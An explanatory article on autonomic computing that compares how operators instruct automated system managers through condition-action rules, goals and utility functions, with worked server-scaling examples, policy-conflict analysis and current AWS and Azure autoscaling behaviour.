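# How operators instruct autonomic managers through rules, goals and utility functions

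## What an autonomic manager is and what the operator tells it

In autonomic computing, software makes the routine adjustments to a computer system and people state the objectives. It began as an IBM research programme. Ganek and Corbi, in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), date the idea to a speech that Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, gave to the National Academy of Engineering on 8 March 2001. The public launch followed in October. According to eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing*, Horn was to issue a manifesto and make the case to technology executives at a conference in Arizona. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort.

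Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, defined the aim as "computing systems that can manage themselves given high-level objectives from administrators". The operator (many papers write "administrator") is the person who runs the system and states the objectives. The autonomic manager is the software that watches a computing resource and adjusts it accordingly. The operator gives the manager a policy, which can take several forms, and the operator's task differs considerably from one form to another.

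### The problem IBM named

IBM's manifesto *Autonomic Computing* (2001) argued that complexity had become the main obstacle to progress in computing. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, the work of more than 4,000 programmers. A single server could present hundreds of configuration choices, and a large company had thousands of servers. IBM cited estimates that the world might need over 200 million IT workers within a decade. One precedent it offered was AT&T's automation of telephone switching in the 1920s, which let the company meet the demand for telephones without running out of people to work the switchboards.

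IBM also argued that more staff would not help much, because the adjustments have to happen within minutes or seconds and involve more variables than anyone can follow.

Ganek and Corbi added that companies spent a third to a half of their IT budgets preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that for every dollar spent on storage, another nine went on managing it. They attributed about 40 percent of outages to operator error, which they blamed on the difficulty of the systems and the pressure to decide in seconds, not on poor training. The general complaint is easier to believe than any one of these figures, and some of them deserve little weight. The nine-to-one ratio, for instance, is a remark by an executive at a storage-software company.

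IBM divided the work into configuring, optimising, repairing and protecting systems, and expected automation to arrive in stages. In the scheme that Ganek and Corbi describe, staff at first look after each component by hand. Later the software recommends actions for staff to approve, and then it acts without approval. At the last stage, people only watch the business results and alter the objectives. An operator at that stage can no longer stop a bad action before it happens, so the policy has to include any instructions the operator would have given.

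### The manager's loop

Kephart and Chess described the autonomic manager as a loop of four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) around a shared store of knowledge. The manager can manage a disk drive, a database or a whole application. It reads the managed system through what Ganek and Corbi call sensors and changes it through what they call effectors.

Suppose an online shop runs on ten identical web servers, and a load balancer shares requests evenly among them. Each server can complete ten requests a second. The operator wants customers to wait no more than two seconds on average.

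In the monitoring step, the manager measures how many requests arrive, how long they take and which servers are up. One afternoon, arrivals climb from 90 to 96 a second and the average response time rises from 1 second to 2.5. In the analysis step, the manager compares the response time with the two-second limit and looks for a cause. All ten servers are running, so the extra demand is the likely cause. In the planning step, the manager considers adding a server, changing the memory settings or turning some requests away, and estimates that an eleventh server would cut the average response time to about 0.8 seconds. In the execution step, it starts the web software on a spare machine, adds that machine to the load balancer's list and returns to monitoring.

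The shared knowledge includes the list of servers, past measurements, the operator's policy and a system model. A system model is the manager's estimate of the service level that given settings, resources and demand will produce. IBM Research (2011) put this in general terms: each attribute of the service depends on controls, which the manager can set, and observables, which it can only measure. For the shop, a textbook queueing formula will serve, on the assumption that requests arrive at random and vary in length:

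T = 1 / (μ − λ/n)

Here T is the average response time in seconds, μ is the number of requests one server can complete each second, λ is the number that arrive at the whole pool each second, and n is the number of servers. The manager controls n and observes λ. With ten servers and 90 arrivals a second, T is 1/(10 − 9), or 1 second. With 96 arrivals a second, T is 1/(10 − 9.6), or 2.5 seconds. Adding an eleventh server then reduces T to 0.79 seconds.

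A rise in demand of under 7 percent has more than doubled the wait, which few people would guess without the formula. Small errors in the model have equally large effects. Suppose each server completes 9.7 requests a second, but μ is still set to 10 in the model. When demand falls to 94 requests a second, the manager predicts a wait of 1.7 seconds on ten servers, which is within the limit, and releases the eleventh. Customers then wait 3.3 seconds because the estimate of μ was 3 percent too high, even though the operator's instruction was fine.

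The manager's decisions therefore depend heavily on keeping its model accurate. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, noted that engineers had long used queueing models mainly for occasional capacity planning, whereas a manager has to readjust them continually while the system runs. A manager that learns by trying out settings on a live system gives some users poor service while it learns. At the time, a large database had several hundred adjustable parameters, but Kephart thought a learning algorithm could handle no more than one or two dozen of them in reasonable time.

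In this loop, the manager uses the operator's policy mainly during analysis, to determine whether 2.5 seconds is a problem, and during planning, where the policy specifies what to do or what to aim for.

### Service levels, agreements and policies

A service level is the quality that users receive, such as response time or availability (the share of time for which a service works). A provider promises a service level to a customer in a service-level agreement (SLA), which IBM's glossary defined as a contract to deliver a minimum level of service. SLAs often include financial terms as well. IBM imagined a computing provider that charges more from 8am to 5pm, and a customer whose systems switch to a provider on the other side of the world during those hours. Kephart and Chess listed penalties among the remedies for a broken agreement.

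An SLA binds two parties but does not, on its own, instruct any software, so someone has to turn it into a policy. White, Hanson and colleagues, in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (2004), defined a policy as a representation of "desired behaviors or constraints on behavior" in a standard external form. "External" means that the policy sits outside the manager's program code. A policy also stays in force until somebody changes it. "Add a server whenever the wait passes two seconds" is a policy, whereas "Add a server now" is a command that is finished once the server is running.

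Policies of this sort are older than autonomic computing. Boutaba and Aib's *Policy-Based Management* (2007) traces them to the security rules of the shared mainframes of the 1960s, which determined who could read or change which files. In 1985 Deborah Estrin applied the idea to networks. Organisations had started to connect their internal networks and wanted outsiders to reach only some machines. One of Estrin's sample policies allowed only MIT's computer science researchers to use the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

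Boutaba and Aib trace the use of policy as a general method of management to the doctoral work of three of Morris Sloman's students in 1988. The group organised resources into domains, which are sets of resources under the same policy, so that a change to the policy applies to all of them. Sloman explained in *Policy Driven Management for Distributed Systems* (1994) that keeping policy separate from the program lets people change how automated managers behave without reimplementing them, and use the same managers in other places. If a backup's start time is written into the code, a programmer who wants to move it from one o'clock to three has to edit the program, recompile it, stop the running copy and load the new one.

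Network engineers came to the same idea from a different starting point. In 1989 David Clark proposed that the administrators of each region of the internet should state their terms for carrying other people's traffic. Software would help find a route that met everyone's terms, though Clark expected that people would generally still have to take part. Ten years later the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, was working on a general framework in which the operator writes policies in a management tool and a repository stores them. A decision point, usually a server, interprets the policies, and enforcement points such as routers and firewalls carry out its decisions.

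Most of these systems used rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action", and someone had to derive the rules from what the organisation wanted. Boutaba and Aib observe that researchers had paid little attention to that step. One of their examples shows how easily it goes wrong. A company wants applications in its human resources department to get better service than ordinary web traffic, except where the web traffic belongs to an executive. In one possible version of the rules, every packet to or from an executive's machine gets high priority, other web traffic in the department gets low priority and everything else gets the default. An executive's large file copy would therefore get priority over a colleague's payroll program, although the company's goal did not call for that.

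By 2005 there was an enormous body of research on policy, but most of it concerned rules that directly name an action. Kephart thought the future lay with policies that describe the states people want and leave the actions to the system.

### What counts as control

White and colleagues distinguished three forms of policy. An action policy is a condition-action rule, such as "if the average response time exceeds two seconds, add a server". A goal policy specifies which states are acceptable, such as all those with a response time of two seconds or less, and leaves the manager to work out the actions. A utility-function policy assigns a number to every possible state, such as the shop's hourly profit at each combination of response time and server count, and the manager tries to maximize that number.

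White and colleagues called goal policies more powerful than action policies, because whoever sets a goal need not know the inner workings of the system that pursues it, and they called utility functions more powerful still. More power in this sense does not necessarily give the operator more control. Kephart and Chess were warier, expecting automation to reduce human error greatly but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in stating their goals. They wrote that such mistakes would be very hard to trace and correct because a policy affects the system only indirectly. They also warned that an attacker who tampered with a high-level policy could do far more damage than one who tampered with an ordinary system.

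Operator control, then, needs a more exact meaning than power. It comes down to four questions, which apply to any form of policy.

An instruction needs to express what the operator wants. The shop may care more about delays at the checkout than on the product pages, and it may also care about the cost of the servers. A single two-second limit can't express either preference. The human resources rules also fail to express what was wanted, because they mean something different from the sentence they came from.

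Predicting what the system will do means predicting both the actions the manager will take and the service users will get, and an operator may be able to predict only one of these. An operator who writes "add a server" knows the action but may have little idea how much it will shorten the wait. If the operator instead asks for "two seconds or less", the intended result is clear, but the manager may take actions the operator didn't expect.

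In the shop with the faulty model, the operator could end the long waits without repairing the model by tightening the limit to one second, which would make the manager keep the eleventh server. But the policy would no longer state what the shop wants, and once somebody repaired the model, the shop would pay for servers it does not need. An operator who cannot tell whether the policy or the model is at fault will sometimes change the wrong one.

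To write a policy, an operator may need to know how the servers behave, what a second of delay costs the business, or both, and will probably have to revise the policy more than once. Kephart reported early field studies of administrators that pointed that way. Kephart and Chess wanted psychologists to help find the balance between asking people too many questions and giving them too few options. Utility functions, the form of policy that IBM's researchers ranked highest, were the hardest to specify. Kephart favoured them but conceded that people find them "difficult and awkward to specify", and he did not expect them to be truly useful until somebody built better ways to elicit them.

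## Three kinds of policy and who does the reasoning

Deciding whether to add a server requires predicting how it will change the response time and judging whether the result is worth the cost. The operator can do both in advance and give the manager an instruction to follow, or supply only the judgement and let the manager make the prediction when needed. *An Artificial Intelligence Perspective on Autonomic Computing Policies* (Kephart and Walsh, 2004) makes this difference easy to see by putting action, goal and utility-function policies into a single framework.

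### States, actions and agents

The framework borrows the concepts of state and action from artificial intelligence. A state describes the system at one moment. Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues (2004), in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, treat it as a list of attributes, such as response time and demand, that come directly or indirectly from sensor measurements. An action takes the system from its current state to another, and a policy guides the choice among possible actions. Kephart (2011), in *The Utility of Utility*, redrew the framework as a diagram showing a current state, three possible actions, the state each action leads to and that state's value.

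Let σ(S, a) stand for the state that results from taking action a in state S. The types of policy then come out as follows:

- Action policy: in state S, take action a.
- Goal policy: take any action a for which σ(S, a) is one of the acceptable states.
- Utility-function policy: take the action a for which U(σ(S, a)) is highest, where U gives every state a number.

An action policy does not specify the resulting state, σ. Whoever writes the rule presumably has a result in mind, but the manager never has to work it out. Under a goal or a utility function, the manager does have to work out σ, and in practice it needs a model of the system to do so. If a goal takes several actions to reach, the manager also has to plan the sequence.

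White and colleagues allowed for a looser kind of utility policy, in which the operator ranks the states without assigning them numbers. A ranking is enough when the manager can tell which state each action will produce. The manager needs numbers when it must average over several possible outcomes or add up the values of different services.

The three types of policy closely match three kinds of agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A simple reflex agent follows condition-action rules, like a driver who brakes on seeing brake lights ahead. A goal-based agent also has a description of the situation it should bring about. A taxi's destination, for example, determines which way it turns at a junction. A utility-based agent has a measure of how good each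 situation is, so it can weigh a fast route against a cheap one. In a survey of the field, Huebscher and McCann (2008) suggested that the textbook's general model of an agent had probably also inspired IBM's monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop.

### What the operator has to work out

White and colleagues give the example of a rule that increases a program's share of processor time by 5 percent whenever the response time exceeds two seconds. To write it, an operator has to know that the program is short of processor time and is not, say, waiting for a database. The operator also has to know that 5 percent is a sensible step and that no other program needs the capacity more. None of this knowledge appears in the rule, and the manager only has to measure the response time and make the change.

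Walsh and colleagues objected that people who write rules must be "intimately familiar with low-level details of system function". They considered this incompatible with autonomic computing's long-term aim of letting administrators give instructions at a higher level.

For a goal such as "response time must not exceed two seconds", the operator needs to know what users will tolerate but doesn't need to consider processor shares. The manager searches for a suitable action, which, as Huebscher and McCann point out, uses more computing resources than following a rule. The operator still has to choose a threshold, and all states on the same side of it count as equal. Walsh and colleagues noted that a goal gives the manager no basis for improving on a state that is already acceptable. If the manager can't reach an acceptable state, it also can't identify the least bad one available.

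With a utility function, the operator doesn't have to choose a target in advance. White and colleagues argued that this makes it more powerful than a goal, because the function determines the most valuable goal in whatever situation arises. But the operator has to put a number on everything that should influence the decision, which Huebscher and McCann thought could be extremely hard.

Moving from rules to goals to utility functions does not necessarily reduce the operator's work. An experienced administrator may know which setting to change on a slow server but not how much saving a tenth of a second is worth to the business. For that person, a rule could be the easiest policy to write, even though it requires the most knowledge of the machines.

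### The same servers under each policy

Suppose that 120 requests a second arrive at a service and that each of its servers can complete 50 a second. The queueing formula used earlier for the online shop gives a response time, in seconds, of

T = 1 / (50 − 120/n)

for n servers. Two servers cannot keep up, because each would receive 60 requests a second. The operator is considering one of these policies:

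- Rule: if the response time is above 80 milliseconds, add a server.
- Goal: keep the response time at or below 80 milliseconds.
- Utility function: maximize 100 − (response time in milliseconds) − 10n.

| Servers | Response time (ms) | Meets the goal? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | no | −30 |
| 4 | 50 | yes | 10 |
| 5 | 38.5 | yes | 11.5 |
| 6 | 33.3 | yes | 6.7 |

The service starts with three servers. Under the rule, the manager measures 100 milliseconds, adds a server, measures 50 and stops at four. It does not need the formula. If the service had started with six servers, the manager would have kept all six, because the rule contains no instruction to remove any.

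Four, five and six servers all meet the goal. The number the operator gets depends on how a programmer wrote the manager's search. A search that tries the smallest change first will stop at four, while one written to leave a margin of safety may go to six. An operator who wants to keep the bill down has to add that to the goal.

The utility function subtracts ten points for each server and one point for each millisecond of waiting. A fifth server saves 11.5 milliseconds, for a net gain of 1.5 points. A sixth would save only 5.1 milliseconds, for a net loss of 4.9 points, so the manager chooses five. This choice depends on the ten-point penalty. If using one fewer server were really worth twelve milliseconds of waiting to the operator, four would be better. Neither the rule nor the goal includes a penalty for servers, so it would be unfair to call four or six a mistake.

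### Converting one type into another

An operator can write any goal as a utility function with two values. In the server example, the function is 1 when the response time is at most 80 milliseconds and 0 otherwise. A manager that maximizes it will again rank four, five and six servers equally. In his 2005 paper on research challenges, Kephart accordingly described utility-function policies as extensions of goal policies.

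Converting a goal into a utility function also carries over the goal's defects. In *The Utility of Utility*, Kephart considered a data centre whose operator wants to save energy while keeping every part of the room below a maximum temperature. He multiplied the value of the energy saved by a factor that was 1 if all ten temperature sensors read below the limit and 0 otherwise. The total was therefore zero whether one sensor was too hot or all ten were, although most administrators would much prefer the former. Kephart then replaced the abrupt step with a smooth curve, so that the score falls gradually as each sensor passes the limit and the function no longer just restates the goal.

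Operators can also turn a utility function into rules by solving the optimization for every situation and writing down the answers. In decision theory, "policy" means this list of answers. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a policy as a specification of what an agent should do under all contingencies, and an optimal policy as one that maximizes expected utility. By that definition the utility function is not a policy, although autonomic computing uses the term for both utility functions and rules.

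For the servers, suppose that demand varies and everything else stays the same. Another server is worth adding whenever it would save more than ten milliseconds. At 50 requests a second, for example, two servers give a response time of 40 milliseconds and three give 30, so this is the point at which a third server just pays for itself. Repeating the calculation for larger pools gives these rules, with the thresholds rounded:

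- From 50 to 81 requests a second, run three servers.
- From 81 to 115, run four.
- From 115 to 150, run five.
- From 150 to 186, run six.

A manager with this list would choose the same number of servers as the optimizer, without using the formula or the utility function. An operator could also read the list before switching anything on and object to parts of it.

However, the list is only as accurate as the model used to produce it. If the operator replaces the servers with faster ones that complete 60 requests a second, the best number of servers for 120 requests a second drops from five to four. Somebody then has to work out the list again, whereas the utility function can stay the same as long as the model is updated.

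Kephart gives a real example of a rule becoming outdated, from a data centre with two air-conditioning units. He wrote the best fan speeds as if-then rules based on the operator's temperature limit. With a limit below 76°F, both fans should run at 60 percent. Between 76°F and 84°F, one should be off and the other above 60 percent. Above 84°F, the running fan could slow to 60 percent. Staff then fitted "snorkels" to the lower half of the server racks, which affected the temperature of the air entering them. The best setting changed from both fans at 60 percent to one off and the other at 60 percent, and the energy saving rose from 12 to 14 percent. The old rule would have kept the second fan running unnecessarily.

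It is harder to work back from a rule to what its author values. "At 120 requests a second, run five servers" is the best choice for any server price between 5.1 and 11.5 points, so someone who inherits the rule can't tell whether its author thought servers were cheap or expensive. A year after the framework appeared, *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (Kephart, 2005) still listed the connections among rules, goals and utility functions as an open question, along with algorithms to derive low-level policies from high-level ones. Converting between the three is easy for a handful of identical servers and one formula, but much harder for a real data centre.

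### Calinescu's formal version

Radu Calinescu (2009), in *Run-Time Connector Synthesis for Autonomic Systems of Systems*, restated the three types in terms of what the manager has to know. Calinescu separates the state s, which the manager can only read, from the configuration c, which it can change. In the server example, demand belongs to s and the number of servers to c. A behavioural model f gives the expected next state, f(s, c), for the combinations it covers. With S for the set of all states and C for the set of all configurations, the definitions are:

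- Action policy: S × C → C. For some combinations of state and configuration, it gives a new configuration.
- Goal policy: S × C → {true, false}. It marks each combination as desirable or undesirable.
- Utility policy: S × C → ℝ. It gives each combination a number.

Calinescu points out that a manager can implement an action policy even if f is empty, meaning the manager has no knowledge of how the system behaves. Because the values apply to combinations, an operator can also penalize a setting itself, as the deduction of ten points per server does.

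Calinescu's example is a data centre that divides a pool of servers among services with different priorities. Suppose it has ten servers and two services, A with priority 2 and B with priority 1. Each service needs four working servers to meet its service-level agreement. To allow for breakdowns, the operator would like each to have six, one and a half times what it needs.

Calinescu's action policy gives every service its full allocation. In this example, that would take twelve servers when only ten are available, and Calinescu concedes that it is overoptimistic to assume there will always be enough.

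The goal policy has two conditions. A service may have servers only if every service of higher priority has its full allocation, and a service may have none only if services of equal or higher priority have taken the whole pool. Giving six servers to A and four to B satisfies both conditions, but so does giving six to A and one to B, or all ten to A, even though A can use only six. The conditions sound reasonable, and it takes some checking to find the allocations that nobody would want.

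Under the utility policy, each service scores 0 with two servers or fewer, and its score rises evenly to 1 with six. The manager multiplies each score by the service's priority, adds the results and subtracts a tiny penalty for every server in use. Before the penalty, giving A six servers and B four totals 2.5, while giving A all ten totals only 2. The manager therefore picks the sensible six-four split, but the operator had to supply the scoring curve as well as the priorities.

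Calinescu also added a fourth type, the resource-definition policy, which specifies how the manager should present its system to the outside. The manager uses it to create a new software resource that other managers can read and sometimes adjust. In the example, this resource shows the data centre's current utility and its maximum utility. The formula for the maximum ignores the number of servers available, so the ten-server centre would show about 2.5 out of 3. An operator can see from those figures on a dashboard how much utility the centre is losing because it has too few servers, but not whether the scoring curve is right.

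An extended version also shows how many servers are spare and lets another data centre request them. Calinescu simulated two centres over 20-day periods and found that they achieved higher utility when they could borrow servers from each other. Each centre's utility function gave so little weight to the other's requests that its own services always came first. Unlike the other types, which choose between actions, a resource-definition policy can change which actions are possible.

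Working policies also mix the types. Calinescu's *Reconfigurable Service-Oriented Architecture for Autonomic Computing* describes a policy engine in which every policy has a scope, a priority value for settling conflicts, a condition and an action. The action may be a new setting, a goal or a utility function. An operator can therefore ask the manager to keep every service's response time below 1,500 milliseconds between 9am and 5pm, which combines a goal with a rule's condition.

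### What "higher level" means

White and colleagues are right to rank utility functions above goals in what they let an operator express, since every goal has an equivalent two-valued utility function and most utility functions have no equivalent goal. Rules are harder to place in this ranking. The rule "Never add more than one server at a time" restricts how the system reaches a state. A utility function that scores only the final state cannot express this rule unless the description of the state includes how the system got there.

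The levels also differ in how much work they leave to the machine. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, observed that a goal gives a planning problem structure that planning algorithms can exploit. A general utility function offers no such structure. A manager with a goal can stop at the first acceptable state, whereas an optimizer must establish that no better state remains. This difference hardly matters with four possible server counts, but it does with 20 settings of ten values each, which have 10²⁰ combinations.

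Kephart and Chess expected people to make fewer and higher-level decisions, which the system would carry out through many smaller ones. This leaves the operator with less detail to handle, but it gives them more control only if they can also foresee and correct the results. An operator who writes a rule can foresee the action, and one who sets a goal can foresee the result. In the server example, the operator who writes a utility function expresses their preferences most fully, but has to solve the optimization problem to find out either the response time or the number of servers.

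A mistake in a higher-level policy also has wider effects. If the operator sets the price of a server too low, every threshold in the list of rules shifts, while a mistake in a single rule affects only the range of demand that the rule covers. Once the operator finds the mistake, though, correcting that one price fixes the whole list.

White and colleagues' design limited the operator's authority at every level. A manager had to refuse a policy that would make it break its existing policies or agreements, or propose an alternative. Whoever issued an instruction could "expect, but not assume" that the manager would carry it out. To check for such conflicts, a manager has to predict what a proposed policy would lead to, even if the policy is only a rule.

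## Action policies: condition-action rules

A rule engine is the software that carries out action policies. An operator can usually tell from reading a single rule what action will follow, but predicting what a dozen rules will do together is much harder.

### How a rule engine works

Many policy languages use event-condition-action rules, a form borrowed from databases that react to changes in their own data. In Bell Labs' Policy Description Language (1999), a rule has the form "event causes action if condition". Boutaba and Aib give an example of such a rule, which puts a telephone switch into overload mode when too large a share of calls time out.

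Damianou, Dulay and colleagues (2000), in *The Ponder Policy Specification Language*, presented a similar language from Imperial College London. One of their examples, a rule named loginFailure, locks a user's account after repeated failed logins:

| Part | Text of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Event | `on 3*loginfail(userid)` | Three consecutive failed logins with the same user name |
| Subject | `s = /NRegion/SecAdmin` | The region's security administrator, a person or a program, must act |
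| Target | `t = /NRegion/users ^ {userid}` | The action applies to that user's account |
| Action | `t.disable() -> s.log(userid)` | Disable the account, then record the user name |

Suppose somebody enters the wrong password for one account three times. The monitoring software reports each failure, and the third completes the event. The engine finds the rule, fills in the user name and looks up the account. This rule has no condition, so the engine then starts the two actions in order. If an operator added a condition such as `when time.between("0900", "1700")`, the engine would check it before starting the actions and ignore failures outside those hours. An optional clause specifies what to do if an action fails.

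A manager also needs permission to carry out an action. Moffett and Sloman (1993), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, separated policies that make a manager act from policies that give it the authority to act. In their design, a program called a reference monitor intercepts every action and lets it through only if an authority policy allows it. In their example, a college network manager has to report on the status of a public network but can't do so until somebody grants the right to read that status.

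When one event triggers several rules, the engine must either run them all or choose among them. Policies written in the Simplified Policy Language for the Common Information Model (CIM-SPL), a standard proposed in 2007, specify this in a strategy line and give each rule a priority number at its end. Boutaba and Aib reproduce a rule that enlarges a file system by a quarter when less than a quarter of it is free. The rule has priority 1, and its strategy line makes the engine execute every applicable rule.

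### Reading a rule and switching it off

Moffett and Sloman wanted systems to store each policy as an object that people could create, query and destroy. If a policy had to stay in the program code, they still wanted a separate written version, so that a new software release could not change the policy unnoticed.

In Ponder, operators can also enable and disable a stored policy, and other policies determine who may do so. One example policy gives network administrators this right over the policies for a region's switches. Another lets them delegate the right to other administrators for 24 hours. If loginFailure starts locking the wrong accounts, an operator can find the entries in the log, trace them to the rule and disable it without changing any other rule.

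How easily an operator can read a rule depends partly on the language. IBM's Autonomic Computing Policy Language used XML, a markup format designed for exchange between programs. In an example from Boutaba and Aib, a test for core switches from a particular vendor that do not have 16 ports takes about fifteen lines in this language and one line in IBM's more concise alternative. Even a short rule needs careful reading. Boutaba and Aib write that the file-system rule runs when the file system is 85 percent full, but its condition holds at anything over 75 percent.

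An operator may also understand a rule's action but overlook a consequence. Under loginFailure, anyone who knows a colleague's user name can lock that colleague out by typing three wrong passwords. Moffett and Sloman's example of turning a goal into actions has a similar flaw. The goal is to protect a department's files from fire or media failure. The system copies the files to tape at 10pm, and the duty operator takes the tape to another site at 8am. A fire at 3am would destroy that night's tape along with the file server.

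### When rules conflict

Moffett and Sloman argued that two policies can conflict only if they have something in common, either the managers who must act (the subjects) or the things they act on (the targets). They then sorted the possible conflicts by what overlaps:

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Opposite instructions | The accounts supervisor is both allowed and forbidden to sign cheques |
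| Obligation without permission | The supervisor must sign approved cheques but is forbidden to sign cheques |
| Priorities | Two policies together require more money than the budget contains |
| Duties | One person may both enter a payment and sign the cheque for it |
| Interests | A bank advises one client on a takeover and other clients on investments that the takeover would affect |
| Multiple managers | One manager must take a computer out of service while another must run jobs on it |
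| Self-management | A manager approves their own expenses |

Software can detect opposite instructions, and requirements to do something forbidden, from the form of the policies alone. Opposite instructions are more serious because the engine has no basis for choosing between them and may stop altogether. When a manager is required to do something forbidden, the prohibition determines what happens, although the work may not get done. Detecting the other kinds of conflict depends on knowing what the actions mean. To detect a conflict of duties, for instance, someone has to list the pairs of tasks that one person must not combine.

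Some policy conflicts are undetectable from inside the system. If a maintenance program and a scheduling program each have their own record of the same computer, policies that refer to those records appear to concern two different machines. Moffett and Sloman thought only the system's designers could prevent this, by avoiding duplicate records.

Emil Lupu and Morris Sloman developed these ideas into methods for detecting and resolving conflicts. Their 1997 paper, *Conflict analysis for management policies*, described a tool that looks for overlaps between groups of subjects and targets. Most organisations cannot avoid such overlaps, and many are harmless, so the tool uses rules of precedence to reduce the number of conflicts it shows the user.

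*A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* (Damianou, Bandara and colleagues, 2002) summarises the fuller classification of policy conflicts that Lupu and Sloman published in 1999. It has three conflicts of form: an action is both permitted and prohibited, a manager is obliged both to take an action and to refrain from it, or a manager is obliged to do something it has no authority to do. Sloman noted in a slide titled *Modality Conflicts* that software can find all three by comparing subjects, targets and actions, without interpreting what the policies mean.

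There are several ways to decide which of two conflicting policies takes precedence. Suppose one policy forbids engineers to restart servers and another allows the engineer on call to restart web servers. The engineer on call can restart web servers if the more specific policy takes precedence, but not if prohibitions always do. When Sloman wrote the slide *Precedence*, his group had implemented only precedence for the more specific policy, but he added that administrators need precedence for prohibitions to revoke access.

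Lupu and Sloman also considered giving precedence to the policy "closest" to the managed object, or giving every policy an explicit priority number. Numbers are simple for an engine to compare, but Damianou and colleagues warn that they easily lead to inconsistent behaviour when several people write policies and assign their own numbers.

Other conflicts arise only in particular system states. For example, Calinescu's rule that gives every service its full allocation works only while the pool has enough servers. Software would have to examine every state the system could reach to find all such conflicts in advance.

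### Two sensible rules and an endless loop

Rules can also work against each other without ever applying at the same time. Take the servers from the previous section, where 120 requests arrive each second and each server can complete 50. Three servers give a response time of 100 milliseconds and four give 50. The operator writes two rules:

- If the response time is above 80 milliseconds, add a server.
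- If the response time is below 60 milliseconds, remove a server.

The manager starts with three servers, measures a response time of 100 milliseconds and adds a fourth server. At the next check it measures 50 milliseconds and removes a server, which brings the response time back to 100. Demand has not changed, but the manager will keep adding and removing the same server as long as the rules are in force, a pattern operators call flapping.

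Lupu and Sloman's comparison of subjects, targets and actions would not detect this conflict, because the rules require different actions, neither forbids the other's action, and no response time is both above 80 and below 60. The conflict comes from each action's effect on the response time, which neither rule states. An operator needs the queueing formula, or experience with the servers, to predict it.

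A common remedy is a cooldown, a period after each change when the manager makes no further changes. If the manager checks every minute, a ten-minute cooldown cuts the changes caused by the original rules from 60 an hour to six. But the system still spends half its time on three servers, with customers waiting 100 milliseconds, because both rules still apply once the cooldown ends. A cooldown is more useful when a new server takes several minutes to start, since it keeps the manager from adding another before the first has had any effect.

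Setting the thresholds further apart can stop the loop. If the operator lowers the removal threshold from 60 milliseconds to 40, the manager goes from three servers to four, measures 50 milliseconds and makes no further change. However, the manager then sometimes keeps a server it doesn't need. If demand later falls to 105 requests a second, three servers would give an acceptable 67 milliseconds, but the manager keeps four because they give 42, which is still above the removal threshold. It removes one only when demand falls below 100.

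The right gap also depends on pool size. With nine or more servers, the original thresholds of 80 and 60 would have caused no loop, because removing one server from a large pool adds little work to each of the others. With two servers, even the wider gap causes a loop. At 48 requests a second, two servers respond in 38 milliseconds, so the manager removes one. The remaining server then takes 500 milliseconds to respond, and the manager adds the second one back.

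### What the rule writer has to know

These calculations support the objection by IBM's researchers that people who write rules must know the system's low-level details. To choose 40 milliseconds instead of 60, the operator has to know how much work each server can do and how small the pool may become.

One reply is that operators already have much of this knowledge and have put it into scripts, small programs that automate their routine work. Operators can reuse these scripts in Ponder, because a rule's action can be a script in any suitable language. Damianou and colleagues suggest one that updates the software on a group of computers and restores the old version on all of them if any update fails. An operator who has such a script only needs to add the event that should start it.

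Scripts work well for jobs where the procedure stays much the same, such as backups and software updates. They help less with thresholds, whose best values change with demand and equipment. They also make conflicts harder to find, because a checker that compares the names of actions will not detect that two differently named scripts both restart the same database.

### Step scaling in 2026

Cloud providers still offer rules of this kind. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual servers, which it calls instances, and its autoscaler changes how many a customer is running. AWS's *Step and simple scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, as it stood in August 2026, explains how an operator sets up "step scaling". The operator first creates an alarm by choosing a measurement, a threshold and the number of periods for which the measurement must breach it. The operator then specifies how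 much to add or remove, depending on the size of the breach. In AWS's example, the measurement is a percentage and the steps are:

| Measurement | Change in the number of instances |
|---|---|
| 30 or less | Remove 30 percent |
| Above 30, up to 40 | Remove 10 percent |
| Between 40 and 60 | No change |
| 60 to just under 70 | Add 10 percent |
| 70 or more | Add 30 percent |

Suppose a group has ten instances. When the measurement reaches 60, the autoscaler adds one, making eleven. If the measurement still rises to 70 once the new instance is ready, the autoscaler adds 30 percent of eleven, which is 3.3 rounded down to three, making fourteen. When the measurement later falls to 40, it removes one instance, and at 30 it removes three more, leaving ten.

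The result also depends on timing rules that the table of steps does not show. While a new instance is warming up, the autoscaler calculates percentages from the old group size and counts the new instance towards any increase. If the measurement reaches 70 while the eleventh instance is still warming up, the autoscaler takes 30 percent of ten, which is three. It has already added one of those three, so it adds two more, making thirteen instances rather than fourteen. The autoscaler does not remove any instances until the new ones have warmed up.

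In a very small group, the same steps can make the autoscaler repeatedly add and remove an instance. For a group of one, AWS rounds 10 percent up to a whole instance. If a single instance reaches 60 percent and its work divides evenly between two, each then runs at 30 percent, which is low enough for the autoscaler to remove one. AWS warns operators to leave an adequate margin between thresholds to prevent this flapping. It also tells them to consider whether they can predict the right steps accurately enough, which is close to IBM's old objection. For measurements that rise and fall in proportion to capacity, AWS recommends setting a target level and leaving the step sizes to the autoscaler.

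Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, also has scaling rules, but its autoscaler sometimes skips a removal that the rules call for. Before it removes instances, it estimates whether the removal would trigger a rule to add some back. Microsoft Azure's *Flapping in Autoscale* describes one instance running at 56 percent of its processor capacity, with rules to add an instance above 50 percent and remove one below 30 percent. Adding a second instance lowers the average to 28 percent. The removal rule now applies, but the autoscaler skips it because a single instance would be back at 56 percent. It never blocks an addition in this way, because Microsoft prefers having too many instances to having too few.

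Sometimes the autoscaler removes fewer instances than a rule specifies. In another of Microsoft's examples, 30 instances are running at 65 percent when a rule to remove ten is triggered. The autoscaler estimates that the remaining 20 would exceed the 70 percent limit, so it removes only three. By simple proportion, 27 instances would run at 72 percent, still above the limit, so an operator could not have predicted from the rules that the autoscaler would remove three.

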